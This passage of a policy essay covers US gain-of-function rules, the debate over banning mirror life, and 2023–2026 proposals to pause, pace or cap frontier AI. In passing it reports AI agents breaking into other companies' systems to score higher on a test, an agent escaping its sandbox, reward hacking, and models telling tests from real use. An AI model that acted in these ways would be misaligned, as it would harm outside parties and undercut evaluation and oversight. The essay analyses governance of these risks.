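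Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on drafts of the 2026 policy until the agency dismissed him in August 2025, told Britschgi that officials fought over "how much does the public get to see" and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The final text is a compromise. It provides for a named board and annual reports, but also includes an exception for sensitive information and a fast route for national security. It encourages universities to put local residents on their committees but does not require them to. NIH was more open with its draft rules on laboratory safety that summer, publishing them for two months of comment before making a decision.

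### Research without federal money

American rules on gain-of-function research have always worked mainly through grants. A *New York Times* article on the 2024 policy, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, called on Congress to extend the policy to all such research, regardless of who funded it, but Congress did not do so.

The 2026 policy goes a little further. A university that takes any federal money for life sciences must also look for dangerous gain-of-function work funded by companies or charities and report it to the government every year, but it does not have to stop the work. A private laboratory with no federal funding does not have to report such work, though the policy "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar safeguards. The policy also warns that refusing may count against a laboratory if it later applies for a grant, but this gives no incentive to a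 company that never intends to apply.

An interagency group will look at ways to control privately funded research. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work in the United States would require a new law.

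## Mirror life: deciding before the technology exists

The American funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms, which nobody has made. A mirror organism would be built from molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life, as a left hand is of a right. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had once hoped to create such an organism, called on the world not to make one.

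### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality that Louis Pasteur discovered in 1847. Living things use almost entirely one form of each. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed units. These molecules work by fitting together, as a glove fits a hand, so the enzymes that copy or digest an ordinary molecule usually cannot do the same to its mirror image.

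Chemists can already make mirror proteins and short stretches of mirror DNA. Because the body struggles to break them down, they might serve as longer-lasting medicines, and Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that researchers were considering them for diseases from HIV to Alzheimer's. These molecules cannot reproduce, and the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) does not treat them as a focus of concern.

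A mirror bacterium would be a complete cell with all these molecules reversed. It would feed and multiply like the ordinary bacterium it copied, as long as it had suitable food. People would have to build it, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse everything in the cell at once.

Nobody can yet build even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. The 38 scientists thought mirror life was at least a decade away, and Zimmer gave a range of ten to 30 years. *A Policymaker’s Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), published by the RAND Corporation in November, still gives ten to 30 years. If Zimmer's range was right, it should have fallen to between eight and 28 years by then, so these figures are best read as rough guesses. James Smith, who directs a fund for discussing the risk, told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost of creating mirror life at between $500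 million and $1 billion.

Some of the science needed to make mirror life is moving quickly. On 1 July 2026, a team at the University of Minnesota announced that it had blended dozens of ingredients into simple cells that feed, grow and reproduce (Zimmer and Hernandez, 2026). The cells were not mirror cells, and their makers hesitated to call them alive. Kate Adamala, who led the team, was also the first author of the warning against mirror life.

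### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) is a warning published in *Science* along with a long technical report. Immunologists, ecologists and security specialists signed it, as well as synthetic biologists. The signatories included Tom Inglesby, who had tried to estimate the danger of engineered flu viruses, and Drew Endy, an organiser of the Asilomar anniversary meeting.

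Their first concern was infection. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that alert the immune system, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and its defences usually kill them. Mirror bacteria would get in the same way and might then multiply unchecked. They would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so they might infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

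The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them, and most antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on them. Adamala and colleagues compared a mirror bacterium to an invasive species with few natural predators. They could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They presented this as plausible and acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain.

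They then considered safeguards. Unlike the weakened bacteria discussed at Asilomar, a few escaped mirror bacteria might thrive, since little in nature would keep their numbers down. Designers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that nature does not supply, but mutation or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone else could deliberately remove it or build a version without it.

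Treatments would help only some of the victims. According to WHO, a few existing antibiotics should work, and researchers could probably develop new drugs and vaccines, but making and distributing enough of them would be very hard. Doctors might protect some people, and plant breeders might protect some crops, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. Mirror life would therefore lack a technical solution, because the known remedies are too limited in scale and nobody could test a broader one on the whole living world.

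Adamala and colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked governments not to permit research with that aim and funders not to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a full set of mirror genes or mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine, and thought much research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue.

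Scientists at Asilomar had discussed how to do their experiments safely, but the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life asked whether anyone should do the work at all, and they put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead.

Most of the signatories doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and some had hoped to make them eventually. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two scientists described being excited by the prospect until they learned how deadly the result might be. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019 "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Scientists who give up their own project over its risks deserve a serious hearing because they had reasons to reach the opposite conclusion.

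### Who has discussed it since

People who co-wrote the warning helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that Smith directs, and eleven of them advise it. The fund has organised or paid for much of the debate.

Its first large conference took place on 12 and 13 June 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* puts the attendance at more than 150 experts. The public could watch a three-hour session online, with speakers including Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, according to HEC Alumni's *Risks from Mirror Life* (2025). Margaret Buckingham, who chairs the ethics committee of the Institut Pasteur, said afterwards that "research to create mirror life should not be pursued". Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of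 ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) reports that the subject came up later that year in Manchester, at an annual conference on synthetic life for scientists, engineers, policymakers and "other stakeholders".

At the fund's request, the US National Academies held a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025. Its planners were told to involve journalists and ethicists as well as scientists, security experts and policymakers. *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026), the proceedings of the workshop, records much less agreement than there was in Paris. Participants disagreed about how well mirror cells would survive in nature and how immune systems would respond, and some thought it was too early to choose safety measures.

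Three days later Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, held another workshop in the city, with money from the fund and the National Institutes of Health. It included audience polls and a session on public engagement, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. CSPO, the Arizona State centre that hosted it, applied the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not who said it.

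International bodies took up the subject in 2026. In February, WHO published guidance saying that decisions about such risks need contributions from many groups, particularly in poorer countries, which mirror bacteria might hit hardest. *Mirror Life*, a March brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for international action, such as a global forum, to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could make mirror life.

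People from outside the natural sciences took part from early on, but nearly all were professionals in ethics, policy, security or journalism. No panel of ordinary citizens appears to have studied the question. The people who raised the alarm also arranged many of the meetings. The disagreements at the National Academies show that this did not make the meetings one-sided, but it is a reason to value work that the fund did not pay for, such as RAND's guide.

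### Where to draw the line

Most people in the debate agree that nobody should release a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about how early research should stop. Two signatories of the warning about mirror life wrote *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues) with a philosopher, a social ethicist and a bioethicist. The paper argues that the warning left this question open. Some readers might think the warning allowed every step towards a mirror bacterium until the last one was trivial. Others might think it forbade any research that could ever help make one, which in a sense includes all biochemistry.

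They wanted a stopping point that anyone could recognise and that had some moral meaning. Their model was human gene editing, where scientists may alter cells in a living patient but may not make changes that the patient's children would inherit. That line has held for about 50 years. A rule that permits editing only for "serious" diseases is weaker because people cannot agree on which diseases are serious.

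The table includes their main suggestions and two other possible lines. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins.

| Stop before making | Reason to stop there | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror proteins and DNA** | Keeps furthest from mirror life | Loses long-lasting medicines and research tools |
| **An ordinary ribosome from scratch** | The knowledge could carry over to a mirror one | Loses better protein drugs and basic knowledge of how cells work |
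| **An ordinary cell from scratch** | The knowledge could carry over to a mirror cell | Loses possible uses in medicine, sensing and cleaning up pollution |
| **A mirror ribosome** | A mirror cell could not live without one | May make some mirror drugs harder to produce |
| **A membrane around mirror machinery** | Without an enclosure there is no cell | So close to a cell that stopping later would be difficult |
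| **A mirror cell able to reproduce or to live outside the laboratory** | The danger comes from uncontrolled growth | Safeguards may fail, and there is little reason to make a disabled cell |

Devaraj and colleagues suggested that making a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, though they did not choose a line. WHO reports that some scientists already regard it as a forbidden step. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that the mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could open a path to self-replication. Other participants thought large technical obstacles might remain even after someone had made one.

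The mirror ribosome seems the best of these places to draw the line, mainly because banning it would probably do little harm to medicine. A mirror ribosome might make mirror drugs easier to produce, but chemists can make mirror molecules without one, and WHO expects that chemical methods could supply enough for treatment. If those methods prove inadequate for some valuable drug, governments can reconsider the ban and weigh that drug's benefit against the risk. Drawing the line at ordinary ribosomes or cells would block far more research unrelated to mirror life.

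Devaraj and colleagues thought that public values should guide such choices, but that ordinary people lack the time to learn the biology in depth. The Cambridge review board of 1976 suggests that a small group can learn enough.

### Is a ban premature?

One expert consulted for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making mirror life. This is a weak objection to a ban, because while the technology is far off, people have time to decide before anyone has a product or a career to defend. This is the favourable side of the Collingridge dilemma.

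The critics have a much better argument about the other side of that dilemma, ignorance. *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), a report by a National Academies committee that included Adamala, describes the main issue as "uncertainty rather than demonstrated hazard". A mirror cell could not use most of the nutrients that natural organisms use, which could limit its growth. An organism's danger would depend mainly on what it could do, and much less on the handedness of its molecules. Nobody has done the experiments that would settle these points, so the committee favoured cautious research in stages, with rules that change as the evidence improves. A permanent ban might also do harm by blocking useful related research.

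Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would have trouble with many nutrients, but argue that some nutrients have no handedness and that common bacteria could find enough of these in many natural environments and inside animals. Researchers can test parts of the argument safely, for instance by studying how immune systems react to single mirror molecules. But the committee said that testing whether natural enemies would attack mirror organisms would require a working mirror system, which means scientists would have to make the organism before they could learn whether it was safe.

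The possible losses are also very unequal. Suppose a sceptic is 99 per cent sure that an escaped mirror bacterium would be harmless, and thinks that otherwise it would kill one person in ten. In a world of 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is still about 8 million. These figures are invented, and anyone could use similar arithmetic to argue against almost any new technology if a frightening story were sufficient grounds for it. But experiments on mirror proteins provide some evidence for this risk, and the benefits of a mirror bacterium are small because other methods can provide most of them. On that evidence, a ban on creating the organism is justified now, while the case for restricting the earlier steps is weaker and should depend on further research.

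The National Academies committee also cited mirror life as a reason discussions about rules may have to begin before a technology exists. Its co-chair, Peter Carr, told Frueh (2026), in *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells*, that most synthetic cells seem to pose familiar kinds of risk, but that mirror life could be notably different.

### Why restraint is easier here

Scientists who renounce mirror life give up very little. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to make it, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded projects in the past. The two American grants of 2019 totalled nearly $4 million, according to Particle News. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and no patients are waiting for a treatment that does.

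Governments also have little reason to race to make mirror bacteria. A country that made them alone would not gain the advantage it could gain by arming alone. It would get little that it could not get from chemistry, and an escape could kill its own people and crops. A government therefore has a reason to hold back even if it does not trust its rivals.

Openness helps here because most scientists who might have made mirror life would have done so out of curiosity, without realising the danger. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the threat is avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". A public warning about mirror life still carried some risk of attracting people who want to cause harm, just as a warning about a new weapon may encourage others to build it.

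Refraining from building mirror cells may become harder. Drug companies have reasons to improve mirror molecules, and many laboratories want to build ordinary cells. As these efforts succeed, the remaining work needed to make a mirror cell will become cheaper, and more people will be able to attempt it. The UN board gave this as a reason to agree on limits early.

### The rules by late 2026

The clearest binding rule is the American funding ban, which does not apply to private laboratories that take no federal money. The National Academies committee noted that the older NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA would also cover laboratory work on a mirror cell at institutions under NIH oversight, but those guidelines mainly set containment conditions. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid its members to make a mirror bacterium as a weapon.

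Other limits depend on funders. Several in the United States have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Britain's main public research funder has not gone that far, but it has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

It is harder to establish whether any country has outlawed creating mirror life regardless of who funds it. WHO's February 2026 guidance mentioned no such law. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, had urged governments to pass one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* proposes that governments also encourage or require suppliers to check who is buying critical materials such as synthetic enzymes, which would affect both private and public laboratories.

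## Advanced AI: proposals to pause, pace or limit it, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the scientists who renounced mirror life, the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have products to withdraw and competitors to fear. Even so, researchers and campaigners have called since 2023 for these companies to stop or slow down, and in 2026 the heads of two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, made their own proposals. They share the worry that nobody knows how to keep much more capable systems under human control.

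### Which AI risks lack a remedy

Alignment, getting a model to do what people intend, is difficult because developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line. They first train the model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A model may learn to raise its score in ways nobody wanted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better result on a cybersecurity test.

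Tests do not reliably reveal such tendencies in advance. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

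This reassurance depends on the models' limitations, which are shrinking quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites another METR estimate, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Alignment therefore still lacks both a dependable technical solution and a way to show that a proposed one is adequate.

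Perfect alignment would not prevent the misuse of openly released models, since a model that obeys its user will also obey a criminal. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The International AI Safety Report explains that anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Developers can leave some dangerous material out of the training data, but a user can supply it later. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, several of which publish their models' weights, so an ability that one company restricts today may soon be available to everyone.

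Competition between developers is a conflict of interests of the kind Hardin described. In a June 2026 report summarised by Fudan University, Anthropic made the usual point that a company pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called it, depends on how dangerous the competitors think AI is. In the arms-race payoff table, a country that armed alone got 4, and two that both held back got 3 each. Suppose a company believes that racing carries a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, whether one company races or both do. Racing alone is then worth only 2.8 on average, so the company would rather hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, the company will race too, because racing gets it 1.4 and holding back 0.7. On these invented figures, companies that agree about the danger mainly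 need proof that the others have stopped, while those that think the danger is small also need penalties for racing.

### Whether alignment is ordinary engineering

Many people in the field expect developers to solve alignment the way engineers have solved other safety problems, by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worrying about how to control superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners, before anyone had invented the turbojet.

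Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a more cautious version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

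This view has some support from experience. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is much more pessimistic, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But in his reply to Amodei, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good operations will be enough for superintelligence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also disagrees with Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping the safety researchers.

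LeCun's comparison with aviation shows that the disagreement is about whether researchers can keep learning from failures. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could then build a better aircraft. Alignment researchers can learn in the same way from incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. They cannot count on doing so if a model behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction, because they might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. Ordinary engineering will probably keep improving the models people use now. The claim that it will be ready in time for far more capable models is a forecast that safety work will keep up with capabilities, and METR's findings are evidence that capabilities are currently ahead.

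### The calls to stop, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Most signatories were asking other people to stop, whereas the members of the Berg committee, who asked biologists for a similar pause in 1974, were offering to stop their own experiments.

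Amodei now regards that letter as premature, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently by themselves or deceive anyone. He wrote that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, a remark Ball (2026) discusses in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei has a point that six months would have allowed little useful research. But an agreement would have been easier to reach in 2023, because far fewer companies could train such models and they had less money at stake. The Collingridge dilemma applies here too, since the evidence that persuaded Amodei arrived only after the race had become much harder to slow.

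In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy to do because it committed no one to any action. The same year, OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits of AI systems, and admitted that they did not know how to design a process for this.

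The Future of Life Institute's next appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, went further than the pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform people at essentially every intellectual task. The signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

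The 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as Adamala and colleagues did with mirror life, whereas a six-month pause ends on a set date regardless of what has been learned. Its second condition, public approval, is also unusual, because people might not want a technology even if it were safe. The organisers of Asilomar had left that question out. A law could adopt the statement as a principle, but the statement names no body to judge whether scientists agree or the public approves, sets no threshold for either, and does not specify how capable a model must be before it is forbidden.

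Some supporters have tried to turn the principle into a rule. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a couple who signed proposed that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. They admitted that the limit was coarse, but expected it to cause a significant delay because self-improving AI systems would need enormous amounts of new capacity. A government can see a data centre and estimate its electricity use far more easily than it can judge what the models inside can do.

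### How the companies came to favour slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on agreements on nuclear missiles. But Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

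The next month, employees of several AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for government support for an international effort to develop ways to control how fast AI automates its own development. On 28 July the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) recorded 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The think tank IFP later put the number at over 1,300. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

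OpenAI paused its own training shortly after the Hugging Face breach, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". It paused the training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment it was supposed to work in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

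AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* deliberately defines "pacing" broadly, as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. The definition includes a delay of a few days as well as a pause, which is one extreme of pacing.

### Amodei's delay, waiting period and evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two developments had changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which he said was under way across the industry. The other was the Hugging Face breach, because a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do far more damage.

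His plan had three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry would together control the pace of development, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build it first.

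On 30 November Amodei published the second essay, which sets out principles for an American law and describes the steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. In the most publicised of these, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the delay, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted it. Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

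The waiting period is a more general mechanism, under which a company that finished a significantly better model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from accelerating out of control. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment.

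Lifland's group estimated how far each measure would put off dangerous developments.

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| **Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks** | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| **A 14-day wait for every new model** | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| **A 60 to 90-day wait for every new model** | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

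The six-week delay achieves so little because it stops only one training run. Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn. A waiting period does more because it applies to each new model. Researchers can still use the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the advantage of the new one, but each generation then takes slightly longer to develop, which also delays the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They pointed out that Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two".

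These figures come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, with a wide range of outcomes around each median, and Lifland thought the figure for the pretraining delay slightly too low. Their ranking is more believable than their exact values. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the commercial effect on Anthropic, since a late product loses customers even if research continues. Better protection for the weights could also be worthwhile regardless of its effect on the timetable. But the announcement did much less to postpone danger than it seemed to.

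Someone has to check that a company is keeping its promises, and outside evaluators can do this, although they do not slow anything down themselves. Amodei wants them to have roughly the same access as employees. He said of Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In October Anthropic gave six METR staff such access. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. An evaluator inside the company could, for example, check its usage records to see whether researchers had started using a new model before the wait was over.

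Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model and submit it to tests by the government or licensed organisations. The government could block a model's release, or training inside the company, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. Lifland supported giving the government the authority to block models but doubted that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements while the science of assessing risk is so poor. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because regulators can measure that without deciding how dangerous a model is.

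Lifland's larger objection was that a slowdown within the United States cannot last longer than the American lead over China, which is far shorter than the many years he thinks necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have development resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

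On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

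A limit on intelligence needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one eight days earlier, in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next fragment of a text, usually a word or part of one. If the model gave the fragments that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

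perplexity = e^loss

Loss and perplexity both fall as prediction improves. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics when it reached about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability assigned to the correct fragment rose from 37 to 47 per cent. This modest improvement in prediction accompanied a very large improvement in what the models could do.

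Jakub Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later stages mainly put it to use. He therefore proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. In an interview published on 7 December, he repeated that "we must establish a stopping point".

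Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the losses of Anthropic's own models and offered to collaborate. He considered loss a far better guide to capability than the total computing power used in training, but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. Companies could also easily make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, perhaps by leaving some code out of pretraining and teaching it later. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more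 dangerous.

Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure the first of these gaps in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with published weights, newer models still outperformed older ones with the same perplexity, and this improvement ran at 52 per cent of the rate of the best models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). If the most advanced companies' models behaved similarly, a perfectly enforced cap on perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was not sure they would. Companies would also presumably put more effort into the other methods once pretraining was capped.

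The scores are also hard to compare or check. Each company measures its loss on its own private code, so a 0.9 from Anthropic is not equivalent to a 0.9 from OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* that testing every model on the same text, kept out of everyone's training, would solve this. An outside evaluator could hold the text and run the test. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not set the first limit, propose a penalty for breaking it or name anyone to check compliance.

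Perplexity is worth using as one measurement among several. A limit based on it alone would constrain companies that respect the rule's purpose but leave others plenty of room to work around it. Any workable limit also has to test the finished model, so regulators still face the problem that models may behave differently during testing.

### The case against planning around superintelligence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they do not think its growing intelligence is the right thing to regulate. They argue that AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be checked and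 its performance on open-ended ones. They think AI may come to automate AI research without this leading to superintelligence.

On this account, delaying a model by weeks or months does little good, because hospitals, courts and companies will take far longer to adapt. Governments should instead work on reforming institutions and on resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, which the three describe as the most neglected defence against AI risks. A practical advantage over a limit on capability is that better-protected hospitals and power grids would help even if a foreign company ignored the limit and built a dangerous model, or a criminal used published weights.

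The argument is less convincing about loss of control, because slow adoption by the rest of society offers no protection from a model still inside the company that made it. AI companies have also been the quickest to adopt AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and this did not depend on hospitals or courts first reorganising themselves. The case against planning around superintelligence therefore depends mainly on whether automated research will run into obstacles that computers cannot overcome, such as the need for real-world experience. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan may be right about this, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If that happens, governments would have very little time to find out which side was wrong. Resilience is worth building under either forecast, and it does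 not require giving up the outside evaluators or the waiting period.

### What governments have done

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of governments to that of Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The American government acted quickly in June 2026, but not in the way advocates of pacing AI had in mind.

An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The department used its export powers, and Anthropic had to withdraw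 the models altogether until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

This episode shows that a government can stop the release of a model within hours, without a new law or an agreed measure of intelligence. But a company that does not know why officials objected cannot correct the fault, and outsiders cannot tell whether the order made anyone safer. Amodei's call for a defined procedure now looks more reasonable, but also more self-interested, since Anthropic had been the company affected.

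The US government later took up some of the industry's ideas. Amodei wrote in his second essay that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps for outside evaluators similar to those he had proposed, and that the United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommended that the two governments also use their talks to prepare verification methods. In California, legislators introduced two AI bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on 7 December. Mowshowitz endorsed both but thought they still needed a good deal of work, especially SB 27.

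On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China, but principles of this kind do not slow anyone down unless somebody measures compliance. Burnham has indicated that the principles should come before the separate British AI law that a parliamentary committee requested in September.

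### Who decided, and what they kept secret

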